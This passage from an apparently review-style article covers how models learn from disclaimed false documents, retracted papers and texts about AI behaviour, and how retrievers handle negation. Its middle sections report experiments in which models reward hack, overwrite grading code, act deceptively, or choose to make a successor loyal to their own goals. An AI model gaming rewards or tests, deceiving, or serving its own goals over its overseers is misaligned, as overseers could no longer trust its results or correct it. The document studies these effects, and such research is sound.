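The most obvious difference from pretraining is how concentrated the claim is. Half of the documents in Slocum and colleagues' training set supported one claim, and the other half were random web pages, mostly unrelated to it. Pretraining data also includes everything else people have written on the subject. Belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. A famous hoax may well appear in that many web documents, but most rumours won't, and their documents would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. But Tian and Rizoiu's model picked up the arson story from only 100 unlabelled passages, so even a small share of the data can be harmful, at least in a small model near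 the end of its training.

Low-rank training is probably a smaller concern. Slocum and colleagues normally used weight updates of rank 64, where the rank is the maximum number of independent directions in the update. Even rank 1, the smallest possible, implanted beliefs well after ten passes through the documents, so a belief needs only a tiny change to the model. The same setup also taught models to tie other behaviour to a document prefix, which suggests that a low-rank update has room to learn "true only under this label". It is still unknown whether full training would help models make better use of a warning.

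The starting point also differs, because Slocum and colleagues began with a finished chat model that could already explain what a disclaimer means, which a model early in pretraining cannot do. Over a whole pretraining run, however, a model is trained on many disclaimers, corrections and verdicts in varied settings, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed with their tags that models can learn to use a marker of reliability when it helps to predict other text. A single finetuning run with the same warning above every document does little to teach this, because heeding the warning doesn't help to predict anything else in the data.

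The most important difference between these documents and real fact-checks is that, below the warning, Slocum and colleagues' texts argue for the claim in confident and consistent detail. A debunking article attributes the claim to someone else, gives reasons against it and usually states the correct fact. Consistency with the false story and direct support for it did most to implant beliefs, and a debunking article has neither. The results therefore provide little evidence about how much a model learns from a well-written debunking article, and they don't show that fact-checks generally spread the claims they reject.

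Slocum and colleagues' results apply much better to text that reproduces a false document in full under a notice, such as an archive of propaganda, a dataset of misinformation with a "false" tag on each entry, or a retracted paper still online with its original arguments. They give developers good reason not to rely on the notice alone for such material.

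## Retractions and descriptions of unwanted behaviour in training data

Slocum and colleagues invented false documents and added warnings to them for an experiment. Retractions produce similar text outside experiments. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice withdrawing it, but copies often stay online and other researchers go on citing the paper. A language model may train on the paper, the notice or both.

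A retracted finding is not necessarily false. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, counted the reasons given for more than 12,000 retractions. Errors or unreliable results were a reason in 27% of them, paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) or manipulated peer review in 22%, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%. A plagiarised result can still be correct, so a model that repeats a retracted finding may be repeating something true, though it should still mention the retraction.

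### Asking models about retractions

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. These were famous cases, chosen for the attention they had received in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, so the retractions were more likely than usual to appear in the models' training data. None of the models could search the web. GPT OSS 120B wrongly described the articles as not retracted 82% of the time, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%.

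The models' answers did contain some information about which articles had been retracted. Thelwall asked the same question about 34,070 articles from eight journals, nearly all of them unretracted. When given the full text, the models wrongly reported a retraction only 55 times. Almost half of the full-text queries produced no usable answer, but the error rate among the rest was about 0.1%, far below the 12 to 18% of retracted articles that the models correctly identified. The models also tended to identify the same retracted articles. All three flagged 14 of the 161, compared with an expected 0.5 if their answers had been unrelated.

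The prompt probably kept the models from reporting some retractions they could have recalled, because it told them to answer from the title and abstract and to copy out the retraction notice if there was one. Many of the wrong answers came with an explanation such as "The provided text does not indicate the article has been retracted." Such explanations were correct about the text provided, which contained no notice, but the models might still have recalled the retraction if asked about the paper's later history.

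Models usually recognise a retraction when the notice is in the text they are given. The larger set accidentally included three retracted articles whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", and models given the full text identified them in eight of nine answers. Here again the models could read the information in context, which is much easier than recalling it from training.

Recognising that a paper has a bad reputation is also easier than knowing its status. Gemma correctly identified a famous retracted paper on superconductivity, but gave data fabrication as a reason. The journal's notice was about how the paper described its materials, measurements and data processing. Gemma's answer could have come from a general memory of scandal.

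A study by Konradin Metze and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, including 50 retracted and 50 intact papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with very many retractions. The rest were by other people named J. Boldt. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's intact papers as retracted, but only about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. The chatbots seem to have associated retraction with Joachim Boldt more than with particular papers. This also suggests that Thelwall's 0.1% would have been higher if the comparison articles had been famous and disputed, and if the prompt had named their authors.

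### Copies without the notice

The models in Thelwall's study may never have trained on the retraction notices, so the result is not clear evidence that models fail to learn from such notices.

Gracia searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific text for training language models, and found about 12,200. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The study's weaknesses are that a single AI model did the readings, the first check of the matching rule failed, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools in this field. But after the failed check, Gracia tested the rule on 150 new cases and found that 145 matches were correct, and even a sizeable error would leave most papers with no notice.

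Language models can miss a retraction partly because journals sometimes publish the notice as a separate document and leave the paper's original page unchanged. The training data may then contain the paper but not the notice. Even if it contains both, a model trains on them at different times and has to connect them by the title. Thelwall similarly suggests that models may store information about a retraction in a form that they rarely retrieve when given the title and abstract.

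Later papers can also keep asserting a retracted result. Gracia drew a random sample of retracted papers and found that 53% were cited a year or more after the retraction. Of the 24 such citations that Gracia's AI reader could confirm, 15 relied on the paper's results and none mentioned that it had been withdrawn. The sample is too small to give a rate, and the reader could not open many of the publishers' sites. But each of those 15 citations is new training text that states the claim without a label.

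Training data can't include retractions made after it was collected, so Thelwall used only articles retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. This deals with the most obvious cases but doesn't guarantee that the training data includes each retraction notice, since a crawler may have saved the article's page years before the journal added the notice.

To test whether a model learns from retraction notices, a researcher would need to know which papers had a notice in its training data, and then compare the model's answers about those papers with its answers about papers that did not. Thelwall's models do not come with that information.

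Gracia tried to trace answers to training data in another field, European Union law, where officials publish corrections to errors in legal texts. One legal training dataset contained the uncorrected wording in 95.5% of the 2,082 cases that could be checked, and Gracia found no correction notices in it. Five models then answered 59 questions about corrected passages from memory. They committed to one version in 127 of 295 answers, and 45% of those were wrong. But a model trained on the legal dataset preferred the erroneous wording no more often than its base model did (53.0% of pairs against 54.6%), so the wrong answers can't be attributed to that dataset.

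In a further test, the models saw both wordings side by side and had to say which was correct. They chose the corrected one 53% of the time, and the larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When each wording carried its date and a note identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99 to 100% of the time. That task is easy, since the note more or less states the answer, but it shows that the same models which fail without a label can use one in the prompt. Gracia says the effect of such labels in training is a separate question.

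### A paper's status and its findings

Whether a model has information about a paper's retraction is separate from whether it treats the paper's findings as true. A model with no information about the retraction may still treat the findings as doubtful. It may also report the retraction when asked about it but repeat the findings the rest of the time.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to rate the quality of 217 well-known articles 30 times each. Most of the articles had been retracted, and the others had been corrected or criticised. None of the model's 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, and 73% of the articles got average ratings between three and four stars out of four. Two other articles were mistakenly entered with a retraction notice in place of the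 abstract, and these scored 1.01 and 1.13. The missing abstracts may have lowered these scores, but the retraction notices presumably did too.

For the second test, the researchers took 61 claims from retracted articles, excluding articles retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. They asked the model ten times whether each claim was true, without giving it the papers.

| Answer | Share of 610 answers |
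|---|---|
| True or probably true | 44% |
| In line with research | 10% |
| Partly true | 13% |
| Debated or uncertain | 11% |
| Not established or not supported | 22% |
| False | 1% |

About two thirds of the answers were favourable to some degree. They included agreement that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known cheetah, though the only fossil is a forgery and the paper was retracted in 2012. Only three of the 61 retractions came after the model's training cutoff, so the cutoff explains very few of the favourable answers.

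The figures don't measure how much the retracted papers contributed to the results. "Green coffee extract reduces obesity" sounds plausible even to someone who has never read the study, and other studies may support some of the claims. The test didn't include similar claims from sound papers, or invented ones, for comparison, so a model that generally tends to agree would have produced much the same table.

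There were five exceptions, in which all ten answers were doubtful. Three of these claims were about Covid-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination). Developers may have trained the model to be careful about public health. An enormous amount of other text also states the accepted view on Covid, far more than has been written against a forged cheetah. In the toy model, this would keep the unlabelled probability of the false claim low.

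Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took 93 retracted stem-cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each paper's conclusion. Naming the retracted paper is correct and doesn't endorse its finding, so the relevant measure is whether the chatbot adds that the paper was withdrawn. ChatGPT-4o drew on retracted papers in 74 answers and noted the retraction in about 60% of them. Grok 3 drew on them in 69 answers and noted the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so its results are weak evidence of how it handles retractions.

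ChatGPT did much better here than GPT-4o mini did when rating articles. The questions were more specific and the model was larger. ChatGPT may also have been searching the web, since it supplied links in some answers about unretracted papers.

AI tools with access to a search engine still make mistakes about retracted papers. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary, whether the paper had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. The three tools built for research did not answer all five correctly for any paper, although the scoring was strict and counted "controversial" as a wrong description of a retracted paper. The researchers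 could not tell whether the tools had failed to retrieve the retraction notice or had retrieved it and reasoned badly.

Most of these models are old, but the problem persists. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). It recommended a peer-reviewed study as the most directly relevant, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B confidently repeated a finding that later corrections had superseded. These are single examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

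### Documents about a model that cheats

Retractions concern claims about the world, but training text can also describe the behaviour of AI systems like the model being trained. Training a model on an article about chatbots flattering their users might teach it only that chatbots do this, or it might make the model flatter its own users more.

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with reward hacking, or gaming a scoring rule. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they generated two sets of synthetic documents about Claude, Anthropic's own model. One set described Claude as always reward hacking when given the chance, and the other described it as never doing so. Neither set included an example of reward hacking. The researchers then trained base models further on one set or the other.

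They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat. One task was to write a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications, where exaggerating the features or playing down known faults counted as reward hacking. The examples in the prompt all showed honest behaviour.

| Model and measure | Before | After the "always" documents | After the "never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
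| Claude Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The first two rows are evidence against the simplest form of the co-occurrence explanation. Both sets of documents were about Claude and used words related to reward hacking about equally often. If the models had only learned to associate Claude with those words, both sets should have made them cheat more. The "never" documents reduced cheating in every model except the smallest, which had trouble staying on task anyway. The "always" documents increased cheating in every model but one, and Hu and colleagues don't know why that one was different.

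A model can train on thousands of texts that describe an unwanted behaviour in order to deny it, and become slightly less likely to do it. This is encouraging, but the word "never" may have contributed little to the improvement. The same documents also made positive claims, such as that Claude aims above all to do what the user intends and that Anthropic's training environments are secure. A model could learn to behave better from these claims alone. The "never" documents also didn't argue for the opposite view, unlike Slocum and colleagues' documents, which did so below their warnings. In both experiments, the models moved in the direction that most of the text supported.

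In the last two rows, even the "never" documents made the largest model somewhat more likely to think about how to maximise its reward. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that some of the documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward, which still presents reward as something to aim for. The model may therefore have learned what the text asserted rather than the behaviour it denied.

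### What further training removed

Models normally go through more training before release, so Hu and colleagues tested how much of the effect would remain after it. They began with very light reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens those that score well. They scored the answers only on format. Haiku still showed the effects of both sets of documents, and the "always" documents also made it more deceptive and more inclined to agree with the user's politics. In a programming test where the model could overwrite the code that graded it, the "always" version tried to do so in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without any documents and 0.01% for the "never" version.

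More realistic training removed the most severe effects, whether it used example conversations or reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. Attempts to overwrite the grading code fell to zero or nearly zero, and the extra deception disappeared except for a small rise in deceptive reasoning in one version. Models trained on the "always" documents still cheated slightly more, although some of the differences may be noise. The "never" documents still reduced cheating after reinforcement learning, but had no effect after training on example conversations.

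Some of the influence may have been hidden rather than removed. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained the models on example conversations, which reduced reasoning about reward to low levels in all of them. They then put the models in a setting that rewarded cheating. All the models cheated more, but those that had earlier been trained on the "always" documents also reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

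The sets were unusually large, at 92 million tokens ("never") and 150 million ("always"). They were placed together at the end of pretraining, and the models were trained on them three times. Most of the change in behaviour came within about the first 59 million tokens, but even that is far more concentrated than anything in ordinary web text.

### Pretraining with different stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to ordinary conditions by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. Only the training material about AI differed between models.

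For one model, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. For two other models, they left the web text unchanged and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one set of documents, the systems took the misaligned action, which served their own goals against the wishes of the people responsible for them, while in the other set they took the aligned action. The documents included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots.

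Each test question described a situation, told the model that it was an AI assistant and offered two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back another 1,503 questions, taken from textbooks, to test whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

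| Training text | Misaligned answers, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned answers, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without AI discussion | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |
| Web text without AI discussion, plus aligned AI | 4% | 4% |

Adding documents about misaligned AI made the model choose the misaligned action modestly more often, but only in situations that the documents described. The model may have remembered what the AI did in those stories. Adding documents about aligned AI greatly improved its answers, both in those situations and in others.

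Tice and colleagues trained one model for each condition and measured only choices between two written options, so the results do not show how a model would act over a long task. The aligned option may also be easy to spot. If so, 5 billion tokens of stories about well-behaved AI could teach a model to pick the nicer-sounding answer. This is a guess, but it would explain why the improvement carried over so well to new situations.

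Further training on the same example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers narrowed the gaps between the models but didn't close them. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. The model that had read about misaligned AI throughout pretraining now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. When they added the same kind of documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm could outlast the further training. Hu and colleagues also put all their documents at the end, which may be one reason some of the effects lasted.

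### Warnings, depictions and denials

The experiments mix warnings about a behaviour, depictions of it and denials of it in different ways. This complicates the work's frequent use as a reason to worry about writing that warns of dangerous AI.

| Text | What it does | Does it test refutation? |
|---|---|---|
| "Claude will always reward hack" | Asserts the behaviour | No |
| "Claude will never reward hack" | Denies the behaviour and describes a better one | Partly |
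| AI discussion removed from web text | Warns, depicts, denies, reports and much else | No |
| Documents about misaligned AI | Depict the behaviour | No |
| Documents about aligned AI | Often depict an AI considering the behaviour and rejecting it | Partly |

A warning can condemn a behaviour and still assert that it is likely, as when someone writes that advanced AI will probably deceive its overseers and that developers must prevent this. A model that trains on this warning and learns that AI systems are likely to deceive has learned what the writer claimed. The problem arises only if the model then behaves the way it has learned that AI systems behave. This differs from the failure to learn a denial correctly, as when a model trains on the statement that cakes are not baked at 450°F and learns that they are.

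The filtering experiment doesn't show whether warnings had this effect. Removing AI discussion lowered misaligned answers from 45% to 31%, but the filter took out safety research, robot films and product news together, so the removal of any of them could have caused the drop. The filtered model was also trained on very little text about what an AI assistant is, and Tice and colleagues think this is why its answers to personality questions were closer to random.

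The documents about aligned AI are the more useful evidence on refutation. The researchers had them written to explain why the misaligned option should be avoided, and in many of them the AI considers a misaligned action before rejecting it. A model trained on these many descriptions of deception and power-seeking chose those actions much less often afterwards, so training text can repeatedly describe an unwanted behaviour without teaching it.

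But unlike a falsity label, these documents make the rejection part of the story and describe what the AI does instead. The equivalent for the cake claim would be an account of a baker who considers 450°F, explains why it would burn the outside and sets the oven to 350°F. A notice above an unchanged recipe doesn't give an alternative temperature.

The form of the training documents also seems to matter. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction, such as public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, but it helped much less than documents written around specific dilemmas. The novels are mostly plot and scenery, and the companion seldom faces a decision like those in the test. The dilemma documents were short and dense, and their similarity to the test questions may explain some of their advantage.

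## How search components rank a claim and its denial

A retrieval system selects the texts that the language model reads. Its index may contain one page that asserts the cake claim and another that debunks it. Whether a search distinguishes them depends on how each component compares the query with a passage.

### Counting shared words

BM25 scores a passage by the query words it contains:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L)]

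The sum runs over the words *t* in the query. The count f(t, d) is how often the word occurs in the passage, |d| is the passage's length in words, and L is the average length in the collection. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rarer words more weight, so "450°F" counts for more than "are". The setting k₁ limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and b controls the penalty for long passages.

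For the query "cakes baked 450°F", the claim "Cakes are normally baked at 450°F" and the denial "Cakes are not normally baked at 450°F" each contain every query word once. With k₁ = 1.2, b = 0.75 and an average document length of 100 words, BM25 multiplies each query word's weight by 1.625 in the claim and by 1.614 in the denial. The denial scores 0.7% lower only because it is one word longer, and adding "very" instead of "not" would have the same effect.

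A debunking article can also outscore a page that asserts the claim, because it tends to repeat the claim it rejects. In a passage of average length, a word that appears three times adds 1.57 times as much to the score as it would if it appeared once.

### Comparing vectors

A dense retriever turns the query into one vector and each passage into another, and ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

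cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Passage vectors don't depend on the query, so a system can compute them in advance and search millions of them quickly. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) lists Qwen3 Embedding among the current encoders that work this way.

Developers usually train these encoders contrastively, raising the similarity between a query and a relevant passage and lowering it between the query and other passages. If most of the other passages are about something else, the encoder can do well by learning to recognise topics. Petcu and colleagues point out that this objective handles negation badly because it separates texts with different content, and a claim and its denial have nearly the same content.

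A toy encoder shows how little one word can matter. Give every word a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and represent a sentence by the average of its word vectors. For a ten-word claim and the same claim with "not" added, the cosine is

10 / (√10 · √11) ≈ 0.95

Replacing one of the ten words with a synonym gives a cosine of 0.90. The toy encoder therefore places the claim closer to its denial than to a paraphrase. Adding "not" to a 100-word passage would give a cosine of 0.995.

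Real encoders do more than average fixed word vectors. Synonyms have similar vectors, and attention lets "not" change how the network represents the words around it, so a real encoder could separate the two sentences much more than the toy encoder does, or less. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most of the encoders tested made the toy encoder's mistake, rating a headline about polar bear research and obesity as closer to its negated version than to a paraphrase.

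*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the effect of "not" in an encoder that handles both text and images. Adding "not" to the name of a concept moved the vector by 31% of its length. If the vectors with and without "not" are equally long, their cosine is again about 0.95. The toy encoder would have given 0.71 for a single word, so the real encoder responded less to "not" in this case.

### Reading the query and passage together

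The usual type of reranker, a cross-encoder, reads the query and a passage as one text, so attention can connect "not" in the passage with the part of the query it affects. This is slow because the model must run again for every query-passage pair.

ColBERT and similar "late interaction" models store a vector for each token, match each query token with its most similar passage token, and add up the similarities. A "not" in the passage affects this sum only if it is the best match for a query token or has changed the vectors of the words around it.

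### NevIR

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether retrievers could correctly rank two nearly identical passages when the difference involved negation. For each of 2,556 pairs of passages from CondaQA, crowdworkers wrote one question that only the first passage answers and one that only the second answers.

In one pair, both passages describe stainless steel replacing nickel in coins. One says this happened "except in the United States and Canada", and the other says it happened throughout those countries and elsewhere in the Americas. The questions are which countries did not replace nickel and which did.

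A retriever gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both questions. Random ordering succeeds half the time on each question, so it gets credit for 25% of pairs. Three people who each tried ten pairs made no mistakes.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated most of the tests, with closely matching results, and added newer models.

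| Type of retriever | Scores in 2023 | Best score in the 2025 reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching (TF-IDF, a relative of BM25) | 2% | 2% |
| Word matching with learned weights (SPLADE) | 8–9% | 10% |
| Dense, one vector per text | 7–11% | 39% (GritLM) |
| Late interaction (ColBERT) | 13–20% | 20% |
| Cross-encoder | 22–51% | 65% (Jina) |
| Language model asked to order the passages | – | 77% (o3-mini) |

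Many scores are well below chance. For dense retrievers, a simple explanation is that they usually rank the same passage first for both questions in a pair. This scores zero, whereas random guessing would sometimes get both right. If the question vector q and the passage vectors d₁ and d₂ all have length 1, a retriever ranks the first passage higher whenever q · (d₁ − d₂) is positive. The two questions are so alike that this number usually has the same sign for both. Weller and colleagues confirmed that the vectors of the two passages were nearly identical. They also found that fully reversed rankings, which would suggest that retrievers reverse the effect of negation, were uncommon.

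TF-IDF scored 2% because Weller and colleagues designed the test to prevent easy word matching. They did not let the crowdworkers use any word that appeared in only one of the two passages, so the score is weak evidence of how well word matching works on ordinary searches.

Cross-encoders did better, as expected, because they read both texts together, and larger ones did better still. MonoT5 scored 28% with 61 million parameters and 51% with 2.85 billion. But architecture isn't the only factor, since GritLM, which compares single vectors, outscored several cross-encoders. Van den Elsen and colleagues could not explain why. They suspect that the best cross-encoder, from the company Jina, was trained on more or better examples of negation.

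They also looked at what the strongest models still got wrong. For example, GPT-4o and o3-mini both failed a question about whether an event was officially organised, where the passages differed only in whether artists were invited to "formal" or "informal" exhibitions. On questions like this, the test measured general knowledge as well as negation.

### The right order in the wrong place

NevIR compares two passages, but a search engine has to rank them among many others. *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts NevIR's passages back into full lists of search results and measures position with the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1/rank for the right passage. A passage scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in second and 0.1 in tenth.

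| Ranking method | NevIR pairs correct | MRR of the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| Combined dense and word-based search | 10.8% | 0.58 |
| Ranker trained only on such pairs | 21.2% | 0.31 |
| Top 20 results reordered by the BGE cross-encoder | 43.4% | 0.74 |
| Top 20 results reordered by Qwen3-14B | 59.0% | 0.75 |

The ranker trained on pairs put more pairs in the right order, but the average rank of the right passage worsened from 4 to 92. A test of pairs alone would have shown only the improvement. The two rerankers improved both the ordering of pairs and the rank of the right passage.

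Qwen3 still often failed to distinguish the two passages. It graded each from 0 to 4 on how well it met the query, and gave both the same grade for 27% of queries. In most of these ties, both got a 4, the grade for passages that explicitly satisfy the query. Tied passages stayed in their original search order.

If a system passes ten results to a language model, the order of the two passages may matter less than these scores suggest. The combined search placed both in the top ten for 93% of queries, so the model would usually have received the right passage along with its near-opposite.

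### CoverageBench-Negate

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, in which the collection contains both the original and a contradictory version of many documents. The test uses CoverageBench, which lists the separate facts that a complete answer on each topic should include, along with documents that support them. A language model wrote a contradictory version of each fact and then rewrote the supporting sentence in each document to match. In one document, it changed the statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that the count "often remains elevated".

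CoverageBench-Negate has 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. For each pair, the researchers searched for the topic and checked which version scored higher. The smallest edits are the cleanest test because they changed less than 2% of the text.

| Retriever | Original scored higher, edits under 2% | Original scored higher, edits over 25% | Original scored higher, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
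| BM25 | 83.9% | 61.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3 (dense) | 58.1% | 60.5% | 56.0% |
| Jina (dense) | 56.3% | 55.2% | 52.2% |

Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 distinguishes the two versions far better than the dense retrievers, which they say cannot do so reliably. The figures show that BM25 scores them differently, but not that it detects the contradiction.

The query is only a topic, such as a child's recovery from an infection, and both documents cover it, so the query gives no reason to rank the original higher. Even a retriever that captured the meaning of both documents perfectly could reasonably score them equally and end up near 50%. NevIR is a better test in this respect because each of its questions has one right passage.

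BM25 can score one version above the other because of wording alone. If the query contains "normal", replacing "return to normal" with "remains elevated" removes a match. An edit that adds words but no matches makes the document longer and lowers its score, as in the cake example. An edit of the same size that kept the meaning could lower the score just as much, so comparing the two kinds of edit would show how much of the 83.9% is due to wording.

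The pairs also differ between retrievers, because the comparison included a pair only if both versions appeared in that retriever's top 1,000 results. This left 28,952 pairs for BM25 and 47,054 for Qwen3. Some edits were incomplete. Two people checked a sample of 120 pairs, and one judged that the edited document no longer supported the original fact in 88% of them, while the other judged this in only 58%.

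Abrishamchian and colleagues also measured how many of a topic's facts the top 20 results covered, after adding the contradictory facts to the list and the edited documents to the collection. Average coverage fell by 0.145 for BM25 and about 0.18 for the dense retrievers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The dense retrievers had started higher, so the relative loss was similar for all three, between 21 and 24%. Some loss is likely even for a retriever that handles contradiction well, because the same number of results had to cover many more facts.

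The near-tie in the dense scores is the most important result for debunking. When someone searches for a topic, a dense retriever tends to rank a claim and its contradiction close together, and the scores give little indication of which is which.

### Searching for contradictions in medical research

Sometimes the user wants the denial. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a sentence from a medical answer and looks for research abstracts that support it and others that contradict it. The researchers developed it on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 abstracts, using 124 claims with supporting evidence and 64 with contradicting evidence.

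The study compared five designs by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), calculated separately for the two kinds of evidence. All five used a language model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another (natural language inference). The last two also used a negation filter, which keeps only sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of".

| Design | MRR, supporting evidence | MRR, contradicting evidence |
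|---|---|---|
| BM25 without a filter | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 and dense search combined | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Dense search with 25 negated queries | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Dense search with negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25 with negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

An MRR of 0.023 is close to complete failure. A system could get that score over 64 claims by ranking a contradicting abstract first for one claim and second for another, and finding none for the remaining 62. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the failure partly to "semantic collapse", in which vectors do not distinguish a statement from its negation.

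The table doesn't support that explanation well, because dense search with the filter found contradictions slightly better than BM25 with the filter. BM25 alone did almost as badly as the worst design. The filter and the other changes made with it seem to have mattered much more than the choice between BM25 and dense search.

The worst design also had a flawed scoring formula. In the paper's example, a claim links a protein called ALDH1 to *better* breast cancer outcomes, while an abstract links it to *poor* prognosis. The inference model gave a probability of 0.99 that the abstract contradicted the claim, but 0 when it checked in the opposite direction. The formula averaged these to about 0.50, which hid the contradiction the model had found. Sahoo and colleagues blame the formula elsewhere in the paper.

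Sahoo and colleagues chose BM25 with the filter because it had the best average across all 188 claims, 0.790 against 0.779 for the filtered dense version, and took much less computation to run on 30 million abstracts. The final system did better than unfiltered BM25 on contradiction but worse on support, where MRR fell from 0.927 to 0.810. The researchers suggest that the filter disrupts dense search for support, but they also describe it as acting only on the candidates for contradiction. A separate test of the final design suggests another cause. Judging whole abstracts gave 0.915 for support and 0.156 for contradiction, while judging single sentences gave 0.810 and 0.750. Whole abstracts seem to provide useful context for recognizing support but to make a brief denial harder to detect.

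The filter uses a list of negative phrases like "no evidence of", so it can miss a study that contradicts a claim without using one. For example, a study that reports "poor prognosis" contradicts a claim of "better outcomes" by using opposite terms.

The system had promising results on a few thousand abstracts but performed much worse in the official evaluation, which used the 30 million abstracts in the PubMed database. Human assessors accepted only 5% of the contradictions it submitted, although they accepted none from three of the eight systems they assessed.

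### Negation in the query

When a search for "cakes 450°F" returns a debunking article, the denial is only in the document. Negation in the query causes a different problem. For the search "cakes not baked at 350°F", BM25 would favour pages that contain "350°F", the figure the person wants to exclude.

Telling a claim from its denial and handling an exclusion in a query seem to require partly different skills. Van den Elsen and colleagues compared NevIR with ExcluIR, a set of queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" NevIR's questions often contain a negation too, but its passages differ in what they assert, whereas ExcluIR tests whether a retriever leaves out what the query excludes. When the team trained four types of model on one set, only the cross-encoder improved on the other.

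Encoders also have difficulty retrieving only one side of an argument. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave encoders a claim and an instruction to find arguments supporting or attacking it. With Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter encoder, 39.7% of the results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. If a claim had equally many arguments on each side, a search that stayed on topic but ignored the instruction would be wrong about half the time, so the instruction had only a modest effect. Deleting the word that named the requested side barely changed the similarity scores.

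Adding Qwen3's own reranker reduced the error only to 38.5%, even though a reranker reads the query and the argument together. Reading them together evidently doesn't ensure that a model compares them on the point the user cares about. Retraining the encoder reduced the error to 2% on arguments similar to its training data, but some retrained models returned more arguments about the wrong claim.

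A search system could instead lower the score of any document that matches the excluded term. *E-SENS* (2026) uses such a penalty and reports that it can't distinguish a document about the excluded thing from a good answer that mentions it in passing. A penalty on "450°F" could therefore lower the rank of the debunking article as well as the page it debunks.

### Can one vector express exclusion?

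Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, argue that the trouble with exclusion is built into any system that represents a query as a single vector. They make the argument for encoders such as CLIP, which match text with images. Each concept has its own direction, and an image's score is

score = Σ α_c β_c

where α_c is how strongly concept *c* appears in the image and β_c is its weight in the query. Take the query "a cat without a dog" and two images that differ only in that one also contains a dog. The dog changes the score by α_dog · β_dog. Since α_dog is positive, the image without the dog can win only if β_dog is negative.

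Training on matching pairs pushes β_dog to zero, but rejecting images with dogs would require a negative value. Images that match the query contain no dogs, so α_dog is zero in all of them and β_dog adds nothing to their match scores. The query vector has a fixed length, so any weight on "dog", positive or negative, leaves less for "cat".

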